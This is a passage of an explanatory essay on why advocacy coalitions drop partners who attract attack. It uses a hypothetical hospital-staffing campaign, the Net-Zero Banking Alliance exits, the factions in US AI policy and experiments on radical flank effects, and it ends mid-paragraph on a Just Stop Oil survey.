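# When advocacy coalitions drop a partner that attracts attack, and whether AI catastrophic-risk groups face it

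## What does it mean for a coalition to shed a partner?

In advocacy, a coalition is a set of organizations that coordinate their work on an issue while each keeps its own leadership, members and money. Charities, unions, churches and trade associations form coalitions because few of them can influence a legislature alone. Opponents who cannot easily attack the whole coalition can attack one member and leave the others to answer for it. An ally sheds a partner when it responds to such an attack by ending or hiding their alliance, even if it still agrees with the partner about the issue.

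Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano's *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* reviewed 80 political science articles published between 1985 and 2023 and found three definitions of "coalition". Twelve of the articles counted any groups that wanted the same policy, 59 required some coordinated activity, and six required a formal organization that binds its members. Coordinated activity is the sensible minimum for studying how coalitions drop partners, because groups that only want the same policy have no alliance to end.

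How a coalition can shed a partner also depends on how closely its members are tied together. *Coalitions 101* (M+R, 2014), a guide from a firm that advises nonprofits, describes a range from groups that sign a joint letter, through alliances on a single issue, to formal coalitions, whose members set up a new organization and share strategy and funds. Joint letters are common in AI politics. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than two dozen organizations from left and right jointly urged the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework. A joint letter creates no board that can expel a signatory, but a group that dislikes its co-signatories can decline to sign the next letter.

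### Exit, expulsion and distancing

Suppose a nurses' union, a patients' charity, a doctors' association and a small campaign group called Open Wards form a formal coalition to support a state law on hospital staffing. The hospital owners discover that one unpopular billionaire pays for most of Open Wards' work, and friendly legislators start to call the proposal "the billionaire's bill". Open Wards is now the exposed member, the one that opponents single out for attack. Partner liability is the harm that a group's allies suffer because of its reputation, funding or conduct. In this case, it is the votes, donations and goodwill that the other three groups lose because of Open Wards.

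In an exit, a member leaves by its own decision, as the patients' charity would if it resigned from the coalition to get away from Open Wards. If the other members voted Open Wards out, that would be an expulsion. In distancing, allies reduce their visible ties to a group, openly or quietly, without a formal break. For example, the doctors' association might stay in the coalition and say nothing in public, but ask for the Open Wards logo to come off the leaflets and stop sending speakers to Open Wards events. Some cases are borderline. If Open Wards resigned "to spare the campaign", that would formally be an exit, but it would be closer to an expulsion if its allies had asked for the letter of resignation.

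A partner can become a liability because joining a coalition is a kind of endorsement. Heaney and Leifeld (2017), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, describe joining as a group's decision to lend its name and reputation to the cause. Following earlier work by the political scientist Marie Hojnacki, they list drawbacks that include a loss of autonomy and the public-relations risk of entering a controversial debate. They also say an unlikely partner can help or hurt a coalition. It can impress legislators, because groups that usually disagree have evidently agreed on something, but it can hurt the coalition if powerful people would rather not see those groups together. Even a partner with alarming views may be worth having if it makes its allies look moderate, which is one half of what researchers call the radical flank effect.

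### Breaks that resemble shedding

Most coalitions that end do so for ordinary reasons, and three of these are easy to mistake for a surrender to attack.

One is a disagreement over policy. Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social movement coalitions*, review the case of Feminists for Life, an American anti-abortion group. It had worked with the National Organization for Women on the Equal Rights Amendment and on campaigns against sexual and domestic violence, when feminist organizations did not often discuss abortion. After *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a central feminist issue, the group had more and more trouble finding partners. The allies now disagreed about an issue that mattered to both, which is enough to explain the break even if no opponent exploited the connection.

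Coalitions can also break up when they lose funding. The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network held unions and environmental groups together for ten years, largely because the unions paid for support staff and means of communication. When those resources declined, the network collapsed. Van Dyke and Amos also report ideological differences and communication failures in its last years, so the causes are hard to separate.

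Misconduct is the hardest of the three to separate from shedding, because opponents like to publicize real misconduct. If the treasurer of Open Wards stole from the joint fund, the other members would presumably expel the group whether or not the hospital owners had noticed. But if the members had known about the theft for two years and acted only when a newspaper reported it, the publicity would explain the expulsion better than the theft does.

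In each of these cases, the allies shed a partner if they broke with the group when they did only because an opponent was using it against them. If they would have broken with it then anyway, the break is an ordinary one. Often they might have done so later without the attack, in which case the attack explains the timing of the break better than the break itself.

An attack does not by itself predict a split. Van Dyke and Amos find that outside threats commonly bring groups together, sometimes across differences of class or ideology, and that the end of a threat can break up a coalition. After Democrats won the White House, for example, many Democrats left the movement against the Iraq war and an antiwar coalition dissolved.

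### Evidence of motive

The question is hard to answer because groups rarely admit that they yielded to pressure. Admitting it would show opponents that pressure works and would insult the allies who stayed.

O'Mahoney (2015), in *Why did they do that?*, a paper on method in international relations, addresses the general problem that nobody can perceive another person's reasons directly and that reasons overlap. A union official may want to leave a coalition both because they fear the headlines and because they have long disliked the partner's policy, and might have stayed had only one of these been true. O'Mahoney suggests treating such a combination as a single compound reason, which is less satisfying than finding the real motive but probably closer to how people decide.

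He also disputes the usual advice to trust private papers over public statements, because people shade their motives for every audience. Someone writing an internal memo may hide idealism to seem hard-headed, and someone writing to a spouse may present themselves in a flattering light. To counter general suspicion, he cites a comparison of President Kennedy's public speeches with recordings of his private discussions, which found strikingly similar political beliefs in both. He therefore believes a stated reason by default, unless there is a concrete ground for doubt. There usually is one when a coalition breaks up under attack, because admitting to pressure would be damaging.

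When several explanations remain, O'Mahoney prefers the one that fits the statements, actions and circumstances together, since independent kinds of evidence seldom agree by accident. He has individuals in mind, so the rule needs some care with organizations, where fifteen board members can vote for the same exit for different reasons.

For a coalition, four kinds of evidence bear on the question.

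- **Timing.** The attack has to come before the break. A quarrel that the allies had lived with for years is a poor explanation for an exit one week after a hostile hearing. Timing cannot settle the matter alone, because attacks cluster around big votes, and so do real arguments about policy.
- **Internal records.** Minutes, emails and drafts of a joint letter with one name struck out come closest to the decision, provided that the reader asks whom the writer wanted to impress.
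- **Statements by those who left.** They know things that nobody else does. Those whom their allies forced out may also have a grievance.
- **What changed afterwards.** A group that left over policy should go on to argue for a different policy. A group that ran out of money should cut its other commitments too, and a coalition that expels one member for misconduct should treat an unattacked member the same way. If the departing group instead keeps its position and finds new partners who hold the same views but draw less fire, pressure is the likelier cause.

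Distancing leaves the least evidence of the three kinds of break. One missing signature may mean fear or a busy week, and only a series of them that starts after an attack is strong evidence of distancing.

American banks' exit from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-convened group that helps lenders cut their carbon footprints, shows how such evidence can be combined. Wells Fargo left on 20 December 2024 without explanation, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Says It’s Quitting Climate-Banking Group* (2024). Goldman Sachs had left earlier that month, and Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley soon followed. Republican politicians had spent two years accusing members of possible antitrust breaches, but none of the banks gave this as a reason for leaving. According to BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*, they mostly repeated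 their commitment to helping clients move to a low-carbon economy.

People familiar with the private deliberations, whom The Star (2025) did not name, said more plainly that the banks left to protect themselves from political pressure as Donald Trump returned to office. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton credited his state's investigation for Wells Fargo's exit (Rives, 2024), though a politician who has opened an investigation has an incentive to claim it worked. The alliance closed the following year, and the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections* attributes the closure largely to the departures.

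Pressure is the best explanation, even without an admission, because the timing and the insiders' account both point to it. The banks also say they still support the goal, which makes a change of heart about climate less likely. The case is an imperfect example of shedding, though, because the critics objected to membership of the alliance itself rather than to one embarrassing member.

### The parties to the US argument over AI

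Preemption is when a federal law stops US states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. AI companies that want it argue for one national framework instead of separate state rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The opponents of that moratorium ranged from Senator Bernie Sanders on the left to Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, on the right. The two are not otherwise allies. Agreement on one vote is weak evidence of a coalition, so whether one of the groups below has dropped another depends first on how much they ever coordinated.

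Catastrophic-risk groups are organizations whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or loss of human control. Many have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and EA donors fund many of them. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* identifies the movement's main funder as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The groups disagree with one another. Some, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop the development of advanced AI, while others work with AI companies or accept their money. Leicht's *The Flood* counts only a handful of advocacy organizations in AI safety policy in Washington and warns that funding provokes opponents when it flows too narrowly and visibly. Pixel Envy's *The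 Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* shows that the donor network around Coefficient Giving is already a target.

Labor unions' concerns about AI are jobs, pay and control over work, but they want different things. In an earlier version of *The AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of AI, Gage describes building trades unions that resist calls to halt data center construction because they want the jobs. Unions of actors and screenwriters are fighting over consent and payment for the use of their members' work to train AI. The American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors fund the Guardrails Alliance, a $5 million political committee of tech workers and unions. The committee launched in June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance*. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, had not united these groups behind a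 single position.

Child-safety groups want companies held accountable for how their products affect minors. Fairplay, Encode and Design It For Us favor age checks and a legal duty of care, which would require companies to protect young users from harm. Civil-liberties organizations such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation also want accountability, but they oppose age checks because they see them as an identity checkpoint on the internet. Encode also spends money on elections to support AI regulation, so this camp overlaps with the others.

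The other side consists of technology companies, their investors and the political committees they fund. The best-known committee is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to the November edition of *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Its backers hold that regulation protects established firms and helps China. The industry is divided, however, and the AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network supports candidates in favor of binding rules. As of 6 November 2026, after the midterm elections, Gage put spending by super PACs on the industry side at $27.9 million and spending by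 those that favor regulation at $44.4 million. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million and said it was aiming for 2028.

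## When does a partner cost a group more than it brings?

A group that joins a coalition gives up some autonomy in exchange for the use of its allies' money, staff and information. Political scientists have studied in detail why groups join coalitions but have done much less research on why they leave, so the evidence about leaving is thin and comes partly from studies with other aims.

### Why groups join

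The usual starting point is Marie Hojnacki's *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone* (1997). In her account, a group weighs whether an alliance would improve its chances of success against its wish to keep a distinct identity among politicians and other groups. She tested the idea with a probit analysis, which estimates how different factors change the probability of a yes-or-no choice, and supplemented it with interviews with the groups' representatives. In her sample, 69% of the active organizations belonged to an active coalition.

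A coalition's benefits looked substantial when it included an organization that others considered pivotal to success, or when a group perceived strong organized opposition. They also looked substantial to groups that represent expressive interests, roughly meaning values or causes rather than members' material gain. The drawbacks tended to outweigh the benefits when a group had only a narrow interest in the issue, or when its potential allies signaled that they had little to contribute.

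In the imaginary campaign for a hospital staffing law, the nurses' union is probably pivotal, because legislators will ask what nurses think. An association of dialysis clinics that cares about one clause would do better to lobby for that clause alone. If the same reasoning applies to leaving a coalition, allies should tolerate far more embarrassment from the union than from a small group such as Open Wards. This is plausible, but Hojnacki studied joining coalitions and did not test it.

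Her result on opposition needs care when opponents attack one member rather than the cause. If the hospital owners spend heavily against the staffing law, each of its supporters needs the others more, which fits Van Dyke and Amos's finding that outside threats often bring groups together. If the owners instead spend the money on advertisements about the billionaire behind Open Wards, the other members still need allies but may prefer ones other than Open Wards.

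Pritoni and colleagues' review includes sixteen articles that together tested 77 hypotheses about why an individual group forms or joins a coalition. The data supported 57 of them, including six of seven about prominent or contested issues and all three about third parties who bring potential allies together. Support was weaker for hypotheses about political similarity (seven of eleven), partly because groups with little in common also join forces when it suits their strategy. These counts are only a rough guide, since they give large and small effects equal weight.

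Researchers disagree about whether weaker groups are more likely to join coalitions. Studies supported eleven of twelve hypotheses that weaker groups are more likely to join, but also five of seven hypotheses that stronger groups are. Pritoni and colleagues suggest that both could be true at different levels of resources. Groups with almost no resources make unattractive allies, and the richest see no need to compromise, so the groups in between would join most often. A group like Open Wards might have too little to offer without its donor, but opponents target the donor.

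### Leaders, specialists and tag-alongs

Coalition members do not all contribute equally. The political scientist Kevin Hula, whose work Heaney and Leifeld discuss, distinguishes groups that lead a coalition from "specialists" and "tag-alongs". More peripheral members may lend their names to the letterhead, attend meetings, pay dues or give limited technical advice. Hula and Hojnacki both found that a group's role depends on how much it cares about the issue and how taking part would affect its reputation among other groups.

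A tag-along gets little from a coalition, so a mild embarrassment may be enough to make it leave. Its departure usually does the others little harm, unless its name was its main contribution. If a doctors' association never sends anyone to meetings but its endorsement persuades conservative legislators, losing it can hurt the coalition more than losing a group that does most of the work.

Heaney and Leifeld tested what makes members contribute. In 2003 they identified the 171 most active interest groups in US health policy and interviewed representatives of 168. They also interviewed congressional staff about the groups' partisan reputations, and asked representatives of 74 coalitions which members led the work. The average group belonged to about six of these coalitions and led one or two. For many groups, leaving one is therefore a smaller step than it sounds, because they belong to others.

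Members were more likely to lead when a coalition mixed groups close to Republicans with groups close to Democrats. Each one-point increase in partisan spread was associated with about 30% higher odds that a member would be a leader. Spread ranged from 1.34 to 9.78 across the coalitions. This result held in every version of the model. Groups that shared many other coalitions with their partners were also more likely to lead, but that result depended on whether the model included the number of coalitions a group had joined. The study had only one informant per coalition, and contributions may be easier to notice when members differ.

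This makes partisan embarrassment a particular problem. Suppose the billionaire behind Open Wards is a prominent donor to one party. Groups close to the other party might remain members in name but stop contributing. An executive at a business trade association told Heaney and Leifeld that the association tried to avoid coalitions "too closely associated with any one political party".

Controversy may have a similar effect. In two of the model's four main versions, members were less likely to lead coalitions on highly contentious issues. The association lost statistical significance when the model took the leadership of founding members as given, so it is only weak evidence that groups hold back on contentious issues.

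Reputation gives coalition members a reason to contribute and to stay. Hojnacki's *Organized interests' advocacy behavior in alliances* (1998) points out that each member can benefit from the coalition's work without doing any. Wanting to be known as a good ally may overcome this problem, because future partners want to know how a group behaves in an alliance. But a contribution can only build a group's reputation if allies can readily see it. The same should apply to desertion, so a group that announced its exit in a press release would damage its reputation among allies more than one that gradually stopped answering emails.

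### How ties between groups end

None of the 77 hypotheses that Pritoni and colleagues counted concerns leaving a coalition, partly because they asked why groups form or join one. A review of departures might have found other work, but Christenson and Box-Steffensmeier, who study departures, also write in *Why Amicus Curiae Cosigners Come and Go* that few if any studies explore why ties between interest groups dissolve.

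They examined amicus curiae briefs, the written arguments that outsiders submit to the US Supreme Court in other people's cases. Groups often coordinate on a brief and sign it together, leaving a public record of cooperation they might not disclose in an interview. They studied 167 organizations that had signed at least one brief in every decade since the 1970s, and counted two organizations as tied in a given decade if they signed the same brief. Only about half of the ties from the first decade survived into the next, while many new ones appeared.

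Their statistical model has separate equations for pairs that had not cosigned in the previous decade and pairs that had, so it can show whether the same factors start a tie and keep it going. The number of partners a group already had strongly affected whether it formed new ties, but made little difference to whether existing ties lasted. Groups had a strong tendency to acquire one or two partners, and this tendency weakened with each partner they added. Working in the same industry raised the odds of a new tie by about 55% and the odds that an existing one would survive by about 28%.

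So the reasons for leaving are not simply the opposite of the reasons for joining. A group may look for partners because it has none, and later lose one for a reason unrelated to how many it has.

The study is less informative about ties that end when a group comes under attack. It does not measure whether opponents had criticized a group, and a tie could end because no case that decade interested both organizations. The sample also leaves out every group that stopped filing briefs for a decade, including any that collapsed after a scandal.

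The advocacy coalition framework is another approach, used to study rivals in a policy area over a decade or more. In this framework, shared beliefs and coordinated activity hold each side together, and members can include officials. Researchers using it have mostly studied how coalitions form and remain stable. University of Manchester's *New Publication in the American Journal of Political Science* (2026) describes a recent example, in which Leifeld and Brandenberger explain how coalitions form and last in policy debates.

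Some scholars who use the framework have also begun to describe how coalitions break down, distinguishing fracture, splintering and dissolution. A coalition fractures when internal conflict grows and its members start to coordinate in different ways. In the staffing campaign, the nurses and doctors might keep sharing plans with each other but stop sharing them with Open Wards. A coalition splinters when former allies stop working together entirely and form competing coalitions, as they would if Open Wards left with the patients' charity and started a rival campaign. A coalition dissolves when it leaves the policy area altogether.

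These terms describe the state of the whole coalition, while exit, expulsion and distancing describe the break with one member. Distancing will usually look like a fracture. An expulsion can remove one group and leave the rest intact, or it can splinter the coalition if the expelled group has loyal allies.

A split of this kind divided the American movement against the Iraq war. On one side was United for Peace and Justice, and on the other was ANSWER, short for Act Now to Stop War and End Racism. Inside Higher Ed describes these two coalitions as the main organizers of the movement's nationwide demonstrations. Heaney and Rojas's *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* (2008) examines the split, including how a coalition's leadership affects who comes to demonstrations and how a break changes organizations' positions in the wider activist network.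 This second effect matters because members often have ties to both sides and have to decide which to keep.

Policy & Politics' *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (2026) summarizes a study by Pechmann and Hinkel, who argue that rival coalitions can begin to collaborate after old coalitions dissolve, new actors enter and beliefs converge. A group considering leaving its coalition may therefore find new partners, including former opponents.

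### A rule for staying or leaving

A simple rule can combine these considerations. It is an original illustration, not a finding from the literature, and its numbers are arbitrary. A group stays with a partner while

v + d > p × c + m

where

- v is what the partner contributes, such as money, volunteers, expertise or access to legislators;
- d is the cost of being seen to desert, mainly the loss of trust among other allies;
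- p is the probability that an attack on the partner reaches the group's own supporters;
- c is what the group loses if it does, such as donations, members or votes;
- m is the cost of working together, including meetings, compromises and a less distinct identity.

The rule comes from comparing staying with leaving. If the group stays, it gains v, loses m and expects to lose p × c from the attack. If it leaves, it loses d. Staying is better when v − m − p × c is greater than −d, and rearranging gives the rule.

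Suppose the patients' charity is deciding whether to stay allied with Open Wards, which pays for many of the campaign's organizers. Let v = 10, d = 3, p = 0.5, c = 20 and m = 2. The left side is 10 + 3 = 13 and the right side is 0.5 × 20 + 2 = 12, so the charity stays, by one point. The table shows this case and two changes to it.

| Situation | v + d | p × c + m | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 13 | 12 | Stay |
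| p rises to 0.7 | 13 | 16 | Leave |
| Another ally leaves and c rises to 25 | 13 | 14.5 | Leave |

The charity's break-even probability is 0.55, so it would want to leave well before p reached 0.7, even though its opinion of Open Wards' work had not changed. Opponents can raise p by putting the story where the charity's donors will see it, and they can raise c by making the association look worse.

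A small quarrel can have the same effect as an attack when the margin is this narrow. If arguments over the wording of leaflets raised m from 2 to 4, the charity would leave, at 13 against 14. It could truthfully give the quarrel as its reason, though the quarrel would not have mattered without the risk from the billionaire. This is one way the compound reasons O'Mahoney describes can arise.

Distancing can be better than either staying openly or leaving. When p is 0.7, staying is worth 10 − 2 − 14 = −6 to the charity, and leaving is worth −3. If the charity takes its name off the joint leaflets but still exchanges information with Open Wards, it might keep 6 of the 10 points of benefit, lose 1 point to working costs and 1 to reduced trust, and cut p to 0.3. Distancing would then be worth 6 − 1 − 1 − 6 = −2, slightly better than leaving.

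If real groups face anything like these numbers, many will quietly distance themselves before they consider a public break. A count of resignations would then miss much of the damage an attack does to a coalition.

Before a coalition expels a member, each of the other members has to make a similar calculation, and the coalition's rules determine how many must favor expulsion. A coalition that requires unanimity may be unable to expel a member most of the others want gone, though those others can still leave.

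### How one exit can cause more

In the last row of the table, the charity's possible loss rises from 20 to 25 after the doctors' association, another ally, leaves. Nothing new has happened to Open Wards. One possible reason for the increase is that journalists have fewer members to call, so the charity gets more of the questions. Its donors may ask why it stays when the association thought it had to leave. The departure also looks like confirmation of the criticism, even if the association left for other reasons.

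One small difference between members can lead to a series of exits. Suppose p is 0.5 and m is 2 for all three of Open Wards' allies, and c starts at 20 and rises by 5 with each exit. The sum v + d is 11.5 for the doctors' association, 13 for the charity and 16 for the nurses' union.

At the start the right side is 12 for everyone, so only the doctors' association leaves. Its exit raises c to 25 and the right side to 14.5, so the charity leaves. That raises c to 30 and the right side to 17, so the union leaves too, though it would have stayed if only the association had left. If the association's cost of desertion had been one point higher, its total would have been 12.5, above the right side of 12, and all three would have stayed. A public pledge of mutual support might have raised that cost by one point.

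Exits also change a coalition's makeup. When Democrats left the antiwar movement after Barack Obama's election, the movement broke into smaller coalitions, and its leading organizations expressed more radical and more anti-Obama views. A moderate group that stayed would have had more radical allies without changing its own position. The same change could make an attacked coalition harder to stay in, although the antiwar case did not involve dropping a partner under attack.

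Exits can also discourage further exits. As members leave, those who remain may become pivotal, and Hojnacki's findings suggest that allies particularly value a pivotal organization. If the patients' charity is the last well-known name in the campaign, its exit might end the campaign, and the nurses would blame it. If its d therefore rises from 3 to 5, the charity now stays after the doctors leave, at 15 against 14.5. Whether exits spread depends on whether each one adds more to the danger of staying than to the blame for leaving.

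It is hard to tell from a series of exits whether one caused the next. Banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in quick succession, as the rule would predict if each departure exposed those who remained, but the change of government in Washington could also have raised p for all of them at once. Better evidence would be a member that had decided to stay but changed its mind after an ally left, even though the attack had not grown.

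### Principle, friendship and uncertainty

The rule treats every consideration as one that a group can trade against the others, but some people do not think about their allies this way. A union's leaders may believe it is wrong to abandon a partner because powerful people dislike it, and refuse to do so whatever the consequences. A group may also end or refuse a partnership on principle, as a children's charity might refuse to work with a tobacco company however much the company offered and however unlikely donors were to find out.

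Principle and interest are also hard to distinguish. Pechmann and Hinkel want to add "material beliefs", their term for policy beliefs that incorporate self-interest, to the advocacy coalition framework. A group can come to believe sincerely in a position that also serves it. Its leaders may then feel they are following their conscience when an outsider would say they are calculating what benefits the group.

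The costs d and m partly cover friendship, because friends find it painful to desert each other and easy to cooperate. But friendship can also have effects that these costs don't capture. A director who has campaigned alongside the head of Open Wards for ten years may not consider leaving at all until a board member insists on it. Open Wards may also tell her about the billionaire before the story appears, giving her time to prepare an answer. Shared work in other coalitions could have the same effect. This would fit Heaney and Leifeld's finding that members with more shared ties contribute more, although they did not measure departures.

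Nobody knows p or c with any precision. A charity can survey its donors, but people are poor at predicting how they would react to a future scandal. The value of the alliance is uncertain too. Pritoni and colleagues report contradictory findings on whether groups that form coalitions influence policy more than groups that do not.

The rule also ignores how the risk is spread. A 50% chance of losing 20 points and a 5% chance of losing 200 both give an expected loss of 10. If losing 200 would force the charity to close, its board may reasonably leave to avoid even a 5% chance of that loss.

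Events outside a coalition can quickly change whether a partner is worth keeping. Gillham and Edwards's *Global Justice Protesters Respond to the September 11th Terrorist Attacks* examines how social movement organizations responded in the three weeks after the attacks, when concern about national security transformed the political climate. Groups had to reconsider demonstrations they had already planned in Washington. After such a change, a group considering leaving its coalition has reason to wait for better information, because a public exit is hard to reverse. But leaving will protect it less if the damage is already done.

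The most questionable simplification is that leaving ends the danger. Opponents can keep mentioning a former alliance for years, and supporters may not notice the resignation or may not believe it was genuine. Let q be the probability that the attack still reaches the charity's supporters after the charity leaves. Leaving then reduces the expected loss by only (p − q) × c, so the charity should stay while v + d exceeds (p − q) × c + m.

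With p at 0.7, the charity should leave under the original rule, because 13 is less than 16. If q is 0.3, the right side falls to 0.4 × 20 + 2 = 10, which is less than 13, so the charity should stay. If it left, it would lose Open Wards' organizers and the trust of its other allies, and it would still have to answer questions about the billionaire.

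## Do radical groups help or hurt their moderate allies?

A controversial partner's reputation can be an asset through the radical flank effect, although the rule for staying in a coalition covers only the danger. The radical flank effect is the influence that a movement's radical groups have on its moderate ones. It is positive when the moderates gain support, money or concessions because of the radicals, and negative when they lose them.

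Suppose members of Open Wards start chaining themselves to hospital doors. Some newspaper readers might see the nurses' union, which lobbies politely for the same staffing law, as sensible by comparison. Others might conclude that everyone behind the law, including the union, is a fanatic. Psychologists call the first effect contrast and the second assimilation.

### From women's liberation to civil rights

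In *The Politics of Women's Liberation* (1975), the political scientist Jo Freeman used the phrase "radical flank" for revolutionary women's groups that made other feminists look respectable by comparison. In an article on how the movement was organized (Freeman 1975), she complained that sociologists often confuse a movement with the organizations in it and judge the movement's success by theirs. The distinction matters for radical flanks because a radical group could increase a moderate organization's funding and still set back the cause.

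The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the full term and published the best-known test of the idea in a 1984 article on the funding of civil rights groups. If Black militancy had set off a white backlash against the whole movement, as many people believed, moderate groups should have lost outside donations as the militants became prominent.

Haines tracked the income of seven organizations from 1952 to 1970. According to a Southern Changes review of his later book, they ranged from the moderate National Urban League and NAACP to the radical Student Non-Violent Coordinating Committee. The moderate groups' outside income rose as the radicals emerged, and Haines concluded that the radical alternatives had led white donors to support the moderates.

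Haines's study is weaker evidence than Waging Nonviolence (2022), a publication about protest movements, suggests. The publication cites the study as a sign that history demonstrates the theory fairly well, but Haines had to estimate or do without 46% of the data on outside income, partly because two of the more radical groups, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference and the Congress of Racial Equality, would not release complete records. The missing data matter less because his figures were better for the moderates, whose income the claim is about.

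Establishing cause is a bigger problem than missing data. Haines studied one movement in a period when press coverage, federal law and white opinion were all changing, and he had no similar movement without radicals to compare it with. Donors might have given more to the NAACP even without the radicals. The influence could also run the other way, with radicals turning to drastic tactics because a moderate rival already gets most of the attention and support.

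### Campaigns with an armed flank

In 2015, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, all with drastic goals such as the fall of a government. They found that a simultaneous armed struggle had no general direct effect on a campaign's success, though their case studies contained examples of both help and harm.

Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, ran regressions on a related dataset of campaigns against governments and occupations. A radical flank made state repression more likely and more severe, and was most clearly linked to lower mobilization after the repression. It did not necessarily hold back the campaign's overall progress.

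Groups that lobby for an American law do not usually face troops, so these results have little direct bearing on them. But the results suggest that a government can punish moderates for what radicals did even if the public can tell the two apart, a harm that opinion surveys would miss.

### Experiments on contrast

Experiments can show cause better than history can. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 people and one on climate change with 1,656. Everyone read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group's aims and tactics were moderate or radical, using all four combinations. The second group was always moderate and was described to everyone in the same words, so any difference in how people rated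 it had to come from what they read about the first group.

In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals, depending on the version. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and doused meat trucks with blood and entrails, and in the radical version some members advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics included damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

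Radical tactics by one group raised support for the moderate group. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate one. Both gains were about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which is small by the usual conventions of psychology. People also became slightly more willing to sign the moderate climate group's petition or attend its event. Party affiliation made no difference.

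Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than words, since a group can write its mission statement to make a good impression. Radical aims also did not appear to increase the benefit of radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised the moderate group's support by 0.42 points when the other group had moderate aims, but by only 0.05 when it had radical ones. This difference fell just short of statistical significance and was weaker in the climate experiment, so it may be chance.

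Participants saw the moderate group as less radical when it was presented alongside a group that threw stones. This may have led them to identify with the moderate group more, and therefore to support it more. But the researchers measured how radical the group seemed and how much participants identified with it without manipulating either, so some participants may have identified with the group because they already supported it.

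Simpson and colleagues also point out that their design favors contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. If weeks had passed, a vague bad impression of the radicals might have made people think worse of the moderates. Outside an experiment, people may not compare the groups at all, since someone who sees one report about a blocked road may never hear of the moderate group that wants the same policy. *Do Words Matter* (Testori 2026) separates research on radical flanks, which studies comparisons between factions, from the related question of how people judge climate activism from media coverage.

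### Results that do not agree

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) ran similar experiments for *The Radical Flank* without having seen those results. In the first, 485 people in the UK read a fictitious news story about two student groups protesting against a university's cuts to its sustainable catering. In the conditions relevant here, the main group, PlanetVeg, was peaceful. The other, SuperGreens, was either peaceful too or harassed people who ignored its petition and injured a security guard. Support for PlanetVeg was 4.12 out of seven when SuperGreens was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful. The difference is half a standard deviation, more than three times the effect in the earlier experiments.

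The second experiment involved 455 Americans and a story about fracking. This time the moderate group gained 0.16 standard deviations of support, which was not statistically significant, although people who already sympathized with environmental causes did support it more. The clearest effect was on the violent group, which lost about half a standard deviation of support when the story paired it with a peaceful group instead of another violent one.

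Sebastian Kane, at Stanford, repeated the catering experiment with 127 Americans in December 2025 (Kane 2025, *Replication of The Radical Flank*). They supported PlanetVeg about equally whether SuperGreens was peaceful or violent, with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Many of them gave incomplete answers to a question about what they had just read, and the sample was more liberal than the British one.

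Kane chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.50. By a rough calculation, the plausible range of his result is −0.32 to 0.38. The original estimate therefore looks too high for this audience, but an effect of 0.14 is quite compatible with his result. An experiment would need about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

That explanation does not apply to the largest contrary result. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment on 8,001 people in France, who read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, blocked public transportation or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. Extreme protest did not increase support for a more moderate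 climate group.

Other researchers have found less damage to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK. Extreme protests turned people against the activists who carried them out, but the researchers found no evidence of lower support for the wider movement. In a German survey experiment by Joly, people disliked obstructive protests, but their view of the activists' goals did not change significantly.

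A 2025 systematic review by Chamberlain and Madsen, as summarized in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, concludes that radicals usually either strengthen or weaken moderates rather than leaving them unaffected. Violent radicals seem more likely to harm moderates, but they don't always do so. In the experiments by Simpson and by Dasch, the radicals were violent and the moderates still gained or held steady.

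Audiences may differ in which protest tactics they consider immoral. Hendrik Meyer, a researcher at Hamburg, suggests that blocking cars may offend Germans the way violence offends people elsewhere. If so, a tactic that makes moderates look good in one country could discredit them in another.

The positive effect seems real for some audiences, but it is only a few points, and several experiments failed to find it. The chance that an unpopular member will make the others look better by comparison is therefore a weak reason, on its own, for a coalition to keep that member.

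### Friends of the Earth and the M25

Just Stop Oil, a British group known for disruptive climate protests, spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25 motorway around London. The research group Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey the same people before and after, so it could see whether the protests changed their opinions of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental organization. Of the 1,741 people who answered the first survey, 1,415 also answered the second.

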